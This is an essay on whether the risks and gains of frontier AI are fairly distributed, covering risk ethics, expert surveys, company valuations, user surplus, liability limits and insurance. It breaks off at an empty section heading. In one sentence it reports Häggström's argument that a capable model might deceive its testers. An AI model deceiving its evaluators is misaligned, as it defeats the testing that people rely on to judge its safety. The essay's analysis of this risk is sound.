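# Fair distribution of the risks and benefits of AI development

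## Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their founders, investors and employees receive much of the money it makes. The heads of several of these companies accept that the work carries some chance of a catastrophe, which would reach people who never used the product and who live in countries that had no part in making it. When such an arrangement is fair and what the companies owe everyone else are questions in the ethics of risk. Most of the theory comes from earlier work by philosophers and economists on similar questions about nuclear reactors, chemical plants and motor traffic.

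*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), opens with a thought experiment. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline, of course. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5, and to the other leading AI companies that push ahead in the same way.

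Häggström sees three differences between the driver and an AI company. The passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model brings disaster. The stakes are far larger with AI, both in the good it could do and in the eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks all three are reasons for the company to show more restraint than the driver.

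On permission and on the unknown odds he seems right. The size of the stakes is a harder matter. A passenger with forty years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of death gives up 146 days on average, and gets five minutes for them. A 1% chance of human extinction costs the same person the same 146 days, but the return might be a cure for the disease that would otherwise kill them, or it might be close to nothing. The lopsidedness that is obvious in the taxi needs an argument in the case of AI. (Counting all the future people whom extinction would prevent would supply one, but Häggström has come to regard that as an impractical detour.)

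### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and a decision made with known probabilities. In the last sense, the taxi passengers decide under risk, while an AI company decides under uncertainty because it doesn't know the probabilities. Questions of fairness mostly need only the everyday sense, a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, up to human extinction.

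Judging a gamble ex ante means judging it before anyone knows the outcome, and judging it ex post means judging it afterwards. Häggström's example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated, found this very unlikely, and ended their report by recommending further work. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so ex post nobody was harmed in that way, but those in charge did not know this when they went ahead with the test. The release of GPT-5 did not end the world either, but we can infer little from that about whether it was fair ex ante, since a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster turns out fine 99 times in 100.

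Benefit-sharing means giving exposed people part of the gains from the risky activity, as money, access or ownership. Compensation is based on the exposure or the harm instead of the gains. Suppose the taxi driver earns an extra ten euros by arriving early. Giving some of it to the passengers would be benefit-sharing. Paying each of them a fixed sum for sitting through the jump, whether or not they crash, would be compensation ex ante. Paying the injured after a crash would be compensation ex post, which is difficult if the crash also kills the driver.

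If the risk is real, whether any of these arrangements is fair depends on the terms on which some people may impose that risk on others. People also disagree about how large the risk is, and an answer about fairness does not settle that separate dispute.

### Three roles and seven questions

Multiplying probability by severity gives a number of expected deaths. At one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people the figure is 8,000, as Häggström works out. The number is silent on who took the chance and who came out ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a method for that missing part, which he means as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis. It has three steps:

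1. Identify the people concerned and sort them by role. An exposed person would suffer if the risk came about, a beneficiary gains from the activity that creates it, and a decision-maker settles whether and how the activity goes ahead. One person can hold any of these roles together.
2. Classify the roles more finely and pick out the combinations that are ethically problematic.
3. Deliberate further: weigh risk against benefit for each individual, and then look at distribution, at rights and at power. Experts and journalists, who shape risk decisions without holding a main role, come in at this stage.

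In earlier work on the railways, Hansson and a colleague had taken the roles in pairs and arrived at seven questions:

1. How far do the exposed people themselves gain from the risk?
2. Is the distribution of risks and gains fair?
3. If it is unfair, could redistribution or compensation make it less so?
4. How far do the exposed people decide about their own exposure?
5. Do they have all the relevant information about the risk?
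6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker profit from other people's exposure?

Questions 1 to 3 concern exposed people and beneficiaries, 4 to 6 concern exposed people and decision-makers, and 7 concerns decision-makers and beneficiaries.

The taxi does well on most of these. Everyone in the car gains the same five minutes, knows the odds and can refuse. The ship's crew might have a complaint, as might a four-year-old relative. The proposal is foolish, but if all the passengers agreed to it, it would be hard to call it unfair to them. Frontier AI does badly on the same points. The people exposed to the risks don't decide whether to take them, and they are poorly informed, partly because the companies are too. Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing before release can cover what a model will meet in use, and that a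 capable enough model might deceive its testers. The people who do decide profit from AI, and they know about the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview.

### Placing people in the roles

Who "the exposed" and "the beneficiaries" are depends on the group. A rough placing, leaving aside for now exactly who holds the equity, might go like this:

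| Group | Say in the decision | Share in the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Large: they set the pace and the release dates | Large, mostly through ownership |
| Investors | Indirect, through money and sometimes board seats | Large if the company succeeds |
| Employees | Small: they can object, refuse or leave | Pay, and often shares |
| Paying users | Almost none | Whatever the product is worth to them beyond its price |
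| People who use no AI | None as non-users | Indirect at best, such as a medicine that AI helped to find |
| States with frontier companies | Large, through law | Tax revenue, economic and military strength |
| States without them | Small, mostly over their own markets | Some, through use and trade |
| Children | None | Possibly the longest-lasting, if things go well |

A column for exposure would have nearly the same entry in every row, at least for extinction, which would kill founders along with everyone else. Children stand out a little because they have the most years to lose. They are also the clearest case for question 6, since a small child can't give informed consent.

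States are hard to classify as either deciding or exposed, because the government makes the decisions and the population bears the risk. Citizens of a country that hosts a frontier AI company have at least an indirect say, through elections, over what the company may do. Citizens of other countries have no such vote, although a catastrophe caused by the company would kill them too.

### Which combinations are suspect

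*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies Hansson's second step in detail to rollups, services that process blockchain transactions away from the main chain to make them cheaper. It treats several combinations of roles as suspect, for reasons that carry over to AI fairly well.

An arrangement in which some people decide and benefit without matching exposure is suspect, because their own interests then favour too much risk. This can apply even to AI founders, who would die with the rest of us, because "matching" has to mean something like "in proportion to the gain". Suppose a founder and a farmer face the same 1% chance of dying, and the founder gets a fortune for it while the farmer gets a slightly better weather forecast. The founder can find the gamble worthwhile when the farmer, with the same values and the same beliefs about the odds, would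 not.

The worst-placed people are those who are exposed to the risks of AI but neither benefit from it nor have a say in its development. The usual justifications for imposing a risk on someone are that they agreed to it or are better off for it, and neither applies here. Someone who uses no AI and lives in a country without a frontier AI company is close to this position. How close depends on how much they eventually benefit from AI.

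Some people only benefit. Hardly anyone is in that position with respect to extinction, though an elderly shareholder who will have spent the dividends before any disaster comes is close to it. Such a person profits from a danger to others and doesn't have to answer for the decision.

Paying users benefit and face the risk, but they don't decide. Someone else weighs the two for them and has a stake in the answer. This is common in rollups. Ishmaev and colleagues studied 129 projects and found that operators could change the software instantly in about 86% of them, without first giving users time to withdraw their money, and could freeze withdrawals in about half. A rollup can fix much of this by letting users leave in time. Frontier AI has no equivalent, because customers who cancel their subscriptions lose the benefit but are still exposed to the risk.

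A suspect combination of these roles calls for closer scrutiny but doesn't prove that the risk is unfair. Parents who drive their children to school impose a risk on people who can't consent, and few would object. Hansson's test for overriding a person's right not to be exposed to risk, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The parents probably meet this test, but an AI company would have to show that it does.

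Häggström explains why the medical idea of informed consent can't be extended to everyone exposed to AI risk. If every person on the planet had a veto, any project that affects many people would in effect be forbidden, and the technical progress that created so much wealth would have stopped. Without a veto, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it, so "consent" would be the wrong word. He falls back on collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, but he notes that no such elections take place. Even if the United States held one, most of the people exposed couldn't vote in it.

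Another part of the problem is whose tolerance for risk counts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from some of them. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He also warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If each new model carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release, and several companies are releasing models. Each decision-maker could stay within a personal limit at every release while everyone else faces a total risk that nobody chose.

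### How experts see the gap

The evidence on how specialists place groups in these roles comes mainly from one large survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited in 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability (how exposed the actor is and how badly harm would hurt it) and on responsibility (its obligation and ability to deal with the risk, and its part in causing it).

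AI users and "affected stakeholders" (roughly the general public) had median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. The public's responsibility scores were 2 to 3 on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, which the experts associated more with liability, reputation and regulation than with direct harm. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data were among the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 on most risks, and also had comparatively low responsibility scores.

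Saeri and colleagues call this gap a form of moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because others will bear the loss. They add that the gap is normal in safety-critical industries. For example, passengers die in air crashes that engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing. Aviation makes up for this with mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates very little risk. Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are at an early stage or absent.

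The experts mostly agreed on which groups were the most and least vulnerable or responsible, and differed on the groups in between, so the contrast between the public and the developers is probably the most reliable part of the result. But 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. The vulnerability scores also cover everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination, from which developers are safer than the public. For extinction, the difference would almost disappear.

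The study also defines catastrophe more loosely than the definition above. It counts more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to something like democratic norms. By that standard, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. One of the 18 was the concentration of power in a few hands and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, at 18%, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. The estimate was still 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. The panel thus rated a lopsided division of the gains as a possible catastrophe in itself, but it did not rate how much each actor stands to gain.

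## Who captures the gains from frontier AI

How much each group stands to gain from AI depends on which kind of gain is counted. Owners' returns are the profits, rising share prices and pay that go to AI companies' shareholders and employees. User surplus is the value people get from AI beyond the price they pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30, and someone on the free version keeps the whole value. Wider gains reach people through somebody else's use of AI, for example when researchers find a medicine sooner or incomes rise generally. A claim that "everyone benefits", or that "a few billionaires" do, can be true of only one of these kinds of gain.

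### Owners and employees

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to disclose its accounts and largest shareholders. The price was $83 a share, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, meaning with shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold, and about $1.1 trillion without them. OpenAI is still private, so its value is the one investors accepted in its latest funding round, which Deutscher (2026) reported as $1.25 trillion in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

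The other main figures vary in how far one can trust them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company figure, unaudited) | About $10 billion (stated in public by its president) |
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion at the end of October (company filing, unaudited) | Close to $50 billion at the end of September (stated by its finance chief), and about the same at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
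| Losses | Net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (company filing, unaudited) | $45 billion of cash spent beyond income in 2026, as a forecast (unnamed sources) |

The Anthropic figures come from its filings, as reported in ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) and the Hindustan Times. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reported the remarks by OpenAI's president, and the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported the finance chief's statement and the November figure. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported the forecast of losses third-hand.

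*Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. This is the most reliable revenue figure, though an older one, because American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, while part-year figures are normally unaudited. Annualized revenue is even less reliable because it projects recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of a quarter in which the company took in about $10 billion. Blake noted that the company's figure had come down from about $70 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

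Much of Anthropic's loss is probably a paper charge, the kind a company books when securities it has promised to investors become more valuable. ABC News took the loss as a sign of heavy spending, but it was five times Anthropic's revenue for the same six months, and the company had declared a profit for the second of the two quarters.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus, that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The two had invested roughly $51 billion for stakes worth about $308 billion at the offering price. They also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers, since it has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's over the coming years, whether or not it uses them. Both could therefore make a lot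 of money from Anthropic even if it never made much profit.

Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control of the company through a single share of a special class. ABC News put each founder's remaining stake at more than $17 billion, or about $120 billion in total. Amazon and Google gain more but have no formal vote, though a company's main supplier of computing power can influence it in other ways.

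Employees' holdings are harder to estimate. The gap between Anthropic's diluted and undiluted values is about $400 billion. Part of it is stock options and restricted stock, which companies mostly give to staff, and part may be notes that Amazon can still convert into shares, worth about $128 billion at the offering price. That would leave up to about $270 billion for employees and anyone else with similar rights, on top of the shares employees already own. Though rough, this upper limit suggests that the staff as a group may hold more than the founders.

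A charity is one of OpenAI's largest owners. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% and Microsoft 27%, which left about 47% for employees and other investors. Later funding rounds have probably shrunk all of these stakes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its holding at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of those assets. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and can't spend shares directly. Still, the public has yet to receive most of what it might eventually get through the foundation.

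OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares valued at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, while Sam Altman holds no direct equity and now says he should have taken some. Altman seems to have the most say over OpenAI's releases but has less money at stake in them than Brockman does, although status and outside investments can also encourage a decision-maker to take risks.

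Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) collected press reports that an early investor, the venture firm Menlo Ventures, had turned about $1 billion into an Anthropic stake worth $14 billion. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC also invested, which is one way a country without a frontier company can share in the returns. Ordinary savers become investors through their pension accounts, because index funds buy whatever enters the index. But the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own, according to the Federal Reserve.

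These returns are mostly on paper. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to buy Nvidia's chips. The British magazine Prospect (2026) cited this deal and doubted whether anyone can tell a boom from money moving between balance sheets. If the doubters are right, the people who sold early will have gained at the expense of those who bought late.

### What users get beyond the price

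The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known estimate of user surplus in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). Prices are a poor guide when most people pay nothing, so they used online choice experiments. Each participant chose between keeping a product for a month and giving it up for a sum of money that varied between participants. The share who accepted each sum shows how much people value the product. For generative AI, the average was about $98 a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and some 82 million American adult users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue from such products for the main companies.

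Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year. A rising median matters more for fairness than a rising average, because a few enthusiasts can raise the average.

There are reasons to read these totals cautiously. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and both amounts depend on income. A student in Lagos may get as much from a chatbot as a lawyer in Boston but name a far smaller sum. Some of the value is also defensive. If job applicants use AI to polish their letters because their rivals do, each would want a good deal of money to stop, yet they might all be as well off if nobody used it. Similarly, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many TikTok and Instagram users wanted money to quit on their own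 but would have paid for everyone to quit together.

The experiments also put a monetary value on going a month without any generative AI. Häggström worries about the dangers of building ever more capable models, so the benefit to weigh against those dangers is what a new model adds to the one people already have. That may be close to nothing for somebody who mostly wants help with emails, but it is clearly a lot for a programmer. I know of no estimate of the surplus from that difference, and the published totals can't substitute for one.

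Consumer surveys also miss business use, which now brings in much of the revenue. Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter, according to Blake, and Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. When a firm gets more from AI than it pays, the surplus may go to its customers as lower prices, to its workers as higher wages or to its shareholders as profit. The outcome depends mostly on how much competition the firm faces.

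### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that between 1948 and 2001, American firms outside farming captured about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduced. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

Innovators initially keep only about 7% of the gain from an innovation, because rivals and substitutes limit what they can charge. Their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them, while the benefit to society lasts. In a simplified calculation that discounts future gains at 9% a year, the innovator's share of the total gain is 0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%. If the extra profit shrank by only 5% a year, the share would be 4.5%. Even a monopoly that never eroded would keep only 7%, so once copying is slow, the starting share matters more than the rate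 of copying.

Anthropic at its offering price and OpenAI at its last round were together worth about $2.75 trillion. If that is 2.2% of the value they will create, the total is $125 trillion. At the same discount rate, that equals a permanent gain of about $11 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. So either investors expect an enormous benefit to everyone else, or they expect these two companies to keep a far larger share than innovators usually have, or the shares are overpriced. This calculation is crude because part of the price is an ordinary return on capital, but people who cite Nordhaus to show that the public will get nearly all the gains should say which explanation they believe.

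### Who the users are

Few products have reached so many people as quickly as ChatGPT. *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and almost 100 million paying customers. More than nine in ten users therefore pay nothing, though OpenAI has begun showing ads to some of them.

AI use still rises with national income. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about 16% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Among people of working age, the share was 24.7% in the global North and 14.1% in the global South. Having a frontier company at home does not guarantee wide use, since the United States came 24th, at 28.3%, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64%. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that a country with 1% more income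 per person tended to use its model Claude about 0.7% more per person, so a country twice as rich would use it about 60% more.

The gap may be closing in some respects. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though growth is easier from a low base. Within the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of adults with a degree had used ChatGPT, against 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Education is only a rough stand-in for income, but the two are linked closely enough to suggest that poorer Americans get less of the user surplus.

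User counts also don't measure how much access each person has. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 12% of income for someone who lives on $2,000 a year. That person will use the free version, while a company in a rich country can run the strongest model all day.

### Broad or concentrated

The argument that the gains are widely shared depends on competition. Several companies sell similar models, and customers can switch between them. OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns this year, so investors are currently paying for part of what users receive. If that continues, or if cheaper rivals hold prices down, AI will follow Nordhaus's pattern, and the founders' fortunes will be small compared with the public benefit.

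The opposing case is that AI may reduce wages as well as prices. Most of the technologies in Nordhaus's data left people with jobs to do, and most consumers live on wages. If AI replaces workers, they will lose pay even as prices fall, and part of what used to be wages will go to the owners of the models and the computers. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. Losing 1% of that would be about $120 billion a year, more than the whole surplus that Collis and Brynjolfsson found for that year. Frontier models also cost so much to build that few companies can keep up with the leaders, which might let the remaining companies raise their prices once investors lose patience.

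I find neither case decisive on current evidence.

The movement of profits and wages over several years would settle whether the gains from frontier AI are widely shared. Evidence against this view would include a falling share of national income going to workers, or high margins that last at a few companies after rivals have had time to copy them. Falling prices for the same capability and rising pay in jobs exposed to AI would support it. Choice experiments repeated across income groups and countries would also help, as would tax or survey data on who owns shares in the companies. Public wealth funds or caps on profit could change how the gains from ownership are distributed.

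Knowing how much consumers gain in total would not show who is left out. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (2006) that the makers of HIV drugs captured only about 5% of the drugs' value, with patients getting most of the rest. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year when they arrived in the late 1990s, and at the end of 2002 only about 50,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. Those who died waiting got none of that value, and a cure found with AI's help could reach people just as unevenly.

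## How catastrophic losses fall on people outside the companies

Suppose a company's new model helps somebody build a virus that kills five million people. American regulators value a life at a bit over $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so the loss comes to at least $50 trillion, more than two-fifths of what the world produces in a year. Almost none of the dead would have owned shares in the company. A court could order the company to pay, but the company could not pay that much, so most of the loss would stay with the victims and their families. Because the company can foresee this before it releases the model, it has less reason to be careful than if it expected to pay in full.

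### Where the bill stops

Under limited liability, shareholders of a bankrupt company lose only their shares, so the families could not claim against Amazon's warehouses or a founder's house. People who sold their shares earlier keep the money. A court can hold executives personally liable for their own wrongdoing, but no executive has anything like $50 trillion.

That leaves the company to pay, but damages on this scale exceed everything it owns. A market value of $1 trillion is investors' guess about future profits, and most of it would vanish on the day of the catastrophe without going to the victims. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in its share offering and the private placement alongside it, according to EconoTimes. If it still had all of that and gave it to the families, the money would cover about a quarter of one percent of the loss.

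Economists call a party judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it causes because they exceed its assets and insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care a party takes. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A company that owns only A, where A is less than L, minimizes x + p(x)A instead. Each dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little.

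This holds under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was at fault. Shavell found the problem milder under a rule that a careful company owes nothing, because taking proper care then frees the company from paying any of A. But the court has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard to judge for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

Victims would also have to win in court, and after an extinction there would be no court and nobody to bring a case. After a smaller catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, families would have to prove that a particular company's model helped make the virus, and that the culprit couldn't have made it with a textbook or a rival's model. Many of them would be suing from abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to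 a bribery scandal. He considered legal action against OpenAI, but it came to nothing. Even this dispute, over one false story about one person, raised the question of which country's courts and law applied.

Courts in the United States and Britain also mostly refuse claims for purely financial loss from people who suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI-run cyberattack cuts off a city's power, a restaurant there will usually get no compensation for a month of lost trade. Such indirect losses can be far larger than the direct ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could in the worst case erase several trillion dollars of output, if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

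Governments would probably also pay for hospitals and relief, and they might rescue the company if banks and power grids depended on its models. Relief for victims is welcome, but when taxpayers fund it, people outside the company again bear the loss. The prospect of a rescue does harm even before a catastrophe, because lenders who expect one will not raise the company's interest rate to reflect the danger.

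### A worked example

Suppose a project would gain a company $100 billion but has a 1% chance of costing other people $50 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion, so it can lose at most that much.

| | Expected value, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Company's gain | +100 |
| Company's loss (1% of $1 trillion) | −10 |
| **Company's result** | **+90** |
| Other people's loss (1% of $50 trillion) | −500 |
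| **Result for everyone** | **−400** |

The company goes ahead, although the project costs the world far more than it brings. (The last line leaves out the company's own $10 billion, on the assumption that whatever it loses goes to the victims. If that value simply evaporated, the result would be −$410 billion.)

A company worth $1 trillion that stood to gain $100 billion would accept any risk of losing everything below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. For everyone together, the limit is 0.2%. A company worth $5 trillion would accept only risks below 2%, so by this calculation small companies with little to lose are the most worrying.

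### What users would have to gain

The example leaves out users' gains, which would have to exceed $400 billion, four times the company's own, to change the conclusion. That is a lot but not absurd. Stanford estimated that all AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers in early 2026, so the project would have to provide users with about that much additional value each year for a little over two years.

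The project is worthwhile for society as a whole if the company keeps less than a fifth of its value. The innovators Nordhaus studied kept about 2.2%. At that share, a company that gained $100 billion would leave some $4.4 trillion to other people, and the project would easily be worth doing. The company would keep 2.2% of the gains and face 2% of the losses, so a decision based on its own interests would be roughly right for everyone. This is a serious argument against simply making companies liable for more, because a company that faced the whole loss and kept about 2% of the gain would turn down many projects worth doing.

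But the argument only covers the choice between going ahead and stopping. Suppose $20 billion of extra testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The company would skip the testing because it would save the company only $5 billion in expected losses, even though it would save everyone else $250 billion. Larger gains to users don't change this, because users get the product either way, though perhaps a little later with the testing.

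If a rival was about to release a similar model, users gain access only a few months earlier. The $4.4 trillion in benefits may also go to people other than those who die in a catastrophe.

### Whether the developers' own danger is enough

People who work on AI would also die in a catastrophe, so some people conclude that these workers already have enough reason to be careful.

Founders would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason not to risk one for money. One of Anthropic's founders has a stake of about $17 billion. A project that raised the company's value by a tenth would make that founder $1.7 billion richer, but few people who already have $17 billion would accept a 1% risk of death for that. If founders go ahead anyway, greed is probably not the main reason.

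Founders may think the risk is much smaller than 1%. People who thought the work too dangerous mostly did something else, so those who start frontier companies are not a random sample. Or they may expect a rival to build the same thing regardless, in which case stopping would lower their own risk only from, say, 1% to 0.9%. Every founder can reason like this, and together they can end up running a risk that each would have refused alone.

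Staff who want only to protect themselves also take very few lives into account. If 5,000 people work at the company and each values their own life at $100 million, about ten times the figure regulators use, a 1% chance of losing all of them counts for $5 billion, against a gain of $100 billion. The other eight billion people enter the calculation only if the staff care about them. Many surely do, but in that case the protection comes from their conscience, which they would have even if they faced no danger themselves.

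For anything short of extinction the reply mostly fails. Five million deaths among eight billion people is one in 1,600. A 1% chance of that gives each person a risk of about one in 160,000, which an average American runs on the road in three weeks. Founders can also afford better doctors and a remote house. The two pressures for care, liability and fear, vary with the size of the harm roughly like this:

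| Harm | What victims could collect from a $1 trillion company | Danger to its founders |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in that costs $100 million | All of it, if they sue and win | None |
| A cyberattack that costs $100 billion | Perhaps most of it, at the risk of ruining the company | Slight |
| A pandemic that kills five million | 2% at the very most | One in 1,600, or less with money |
| Extinction | Nothing | Certain death |

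Protection is weakest in the third row, where the harm is more than the company can pay for but not large enough to frighten the people who run it.

Extinction would be an equal or nearly equal loss for everyone, but an AI company's founder stands to gain much more from AI than a farmer who gets a weather forecast from it. A founder's fear of dying is therefore a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

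### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a government "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for data centres. She withdrew the word within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout, and that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. Reporters then found that about a week earlier the company had asked the White House for wider tax credits for AI data centres, and for loans and guarantees for the manufacturers that supply them. OpenAI has since continued to raise money from investors, and no guarantee for its debts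 has become public.

Such a guarantee would put the loss on taxpayers if demand for AI fell short, but it has no direct bearing on a pandemic or a cyberattack. Altman had touched on such events in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, where he said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort. During the row he explained that he had meant catastrophes whose damage only a government could deal with, such as an AI-run attack on critical infrastructure, and added that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. Hardly anyone disputed that taxpayers would cover the company's worst accidents, though Altman and his critics agreed that they shouldn't cover its bad investments.

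Tran notes that states already pay for nuclear losses above the limit of private insurance, and asks what would justify doing the same for AI. Using public money to cover the risks of vaccines and low-carbon energy is easier to defend because both benefit the public at large. Whether the same argument applies to frontier AI depends on how widely its benefits spread.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers could make a company bear some of the cost of its risks by charging more for dangerous work, but mostly they don't yet. Trout, who works for a firm that specialises in AI insurance, and colleagues find that ordinary cyber and liability policies cover most of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) without mentioning AI and at no extra charge. Insurers have begun to respond with exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great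 American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims linked to AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

An insurance exclusion for AI hurts victims most when the company that used the AI is small. If a clinic's AI agent harms a patient and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the patient can collect only what the clinic owns. The effect is less clear for a large developer, because a company without cover has its own money at stake and so has somewhat more reason to be careful.

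The largest losses could go mostly uninsured even if policies don't exclude them. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout and colleagues think that cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Even $10 billion of cover would be 0.02% of the loss in the worked example. For harms of that size, they would rely on a mutual insurer for developers and on government.

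Anthropic also disclosed that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Those limits apply to customers and can't bind a stranger who caught the virus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires such warnings to protect investors, who can avoid losing money by not buying the shares, but other people have no similar way to opt out of a catastrophe.

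### Bills to limit or extend liability

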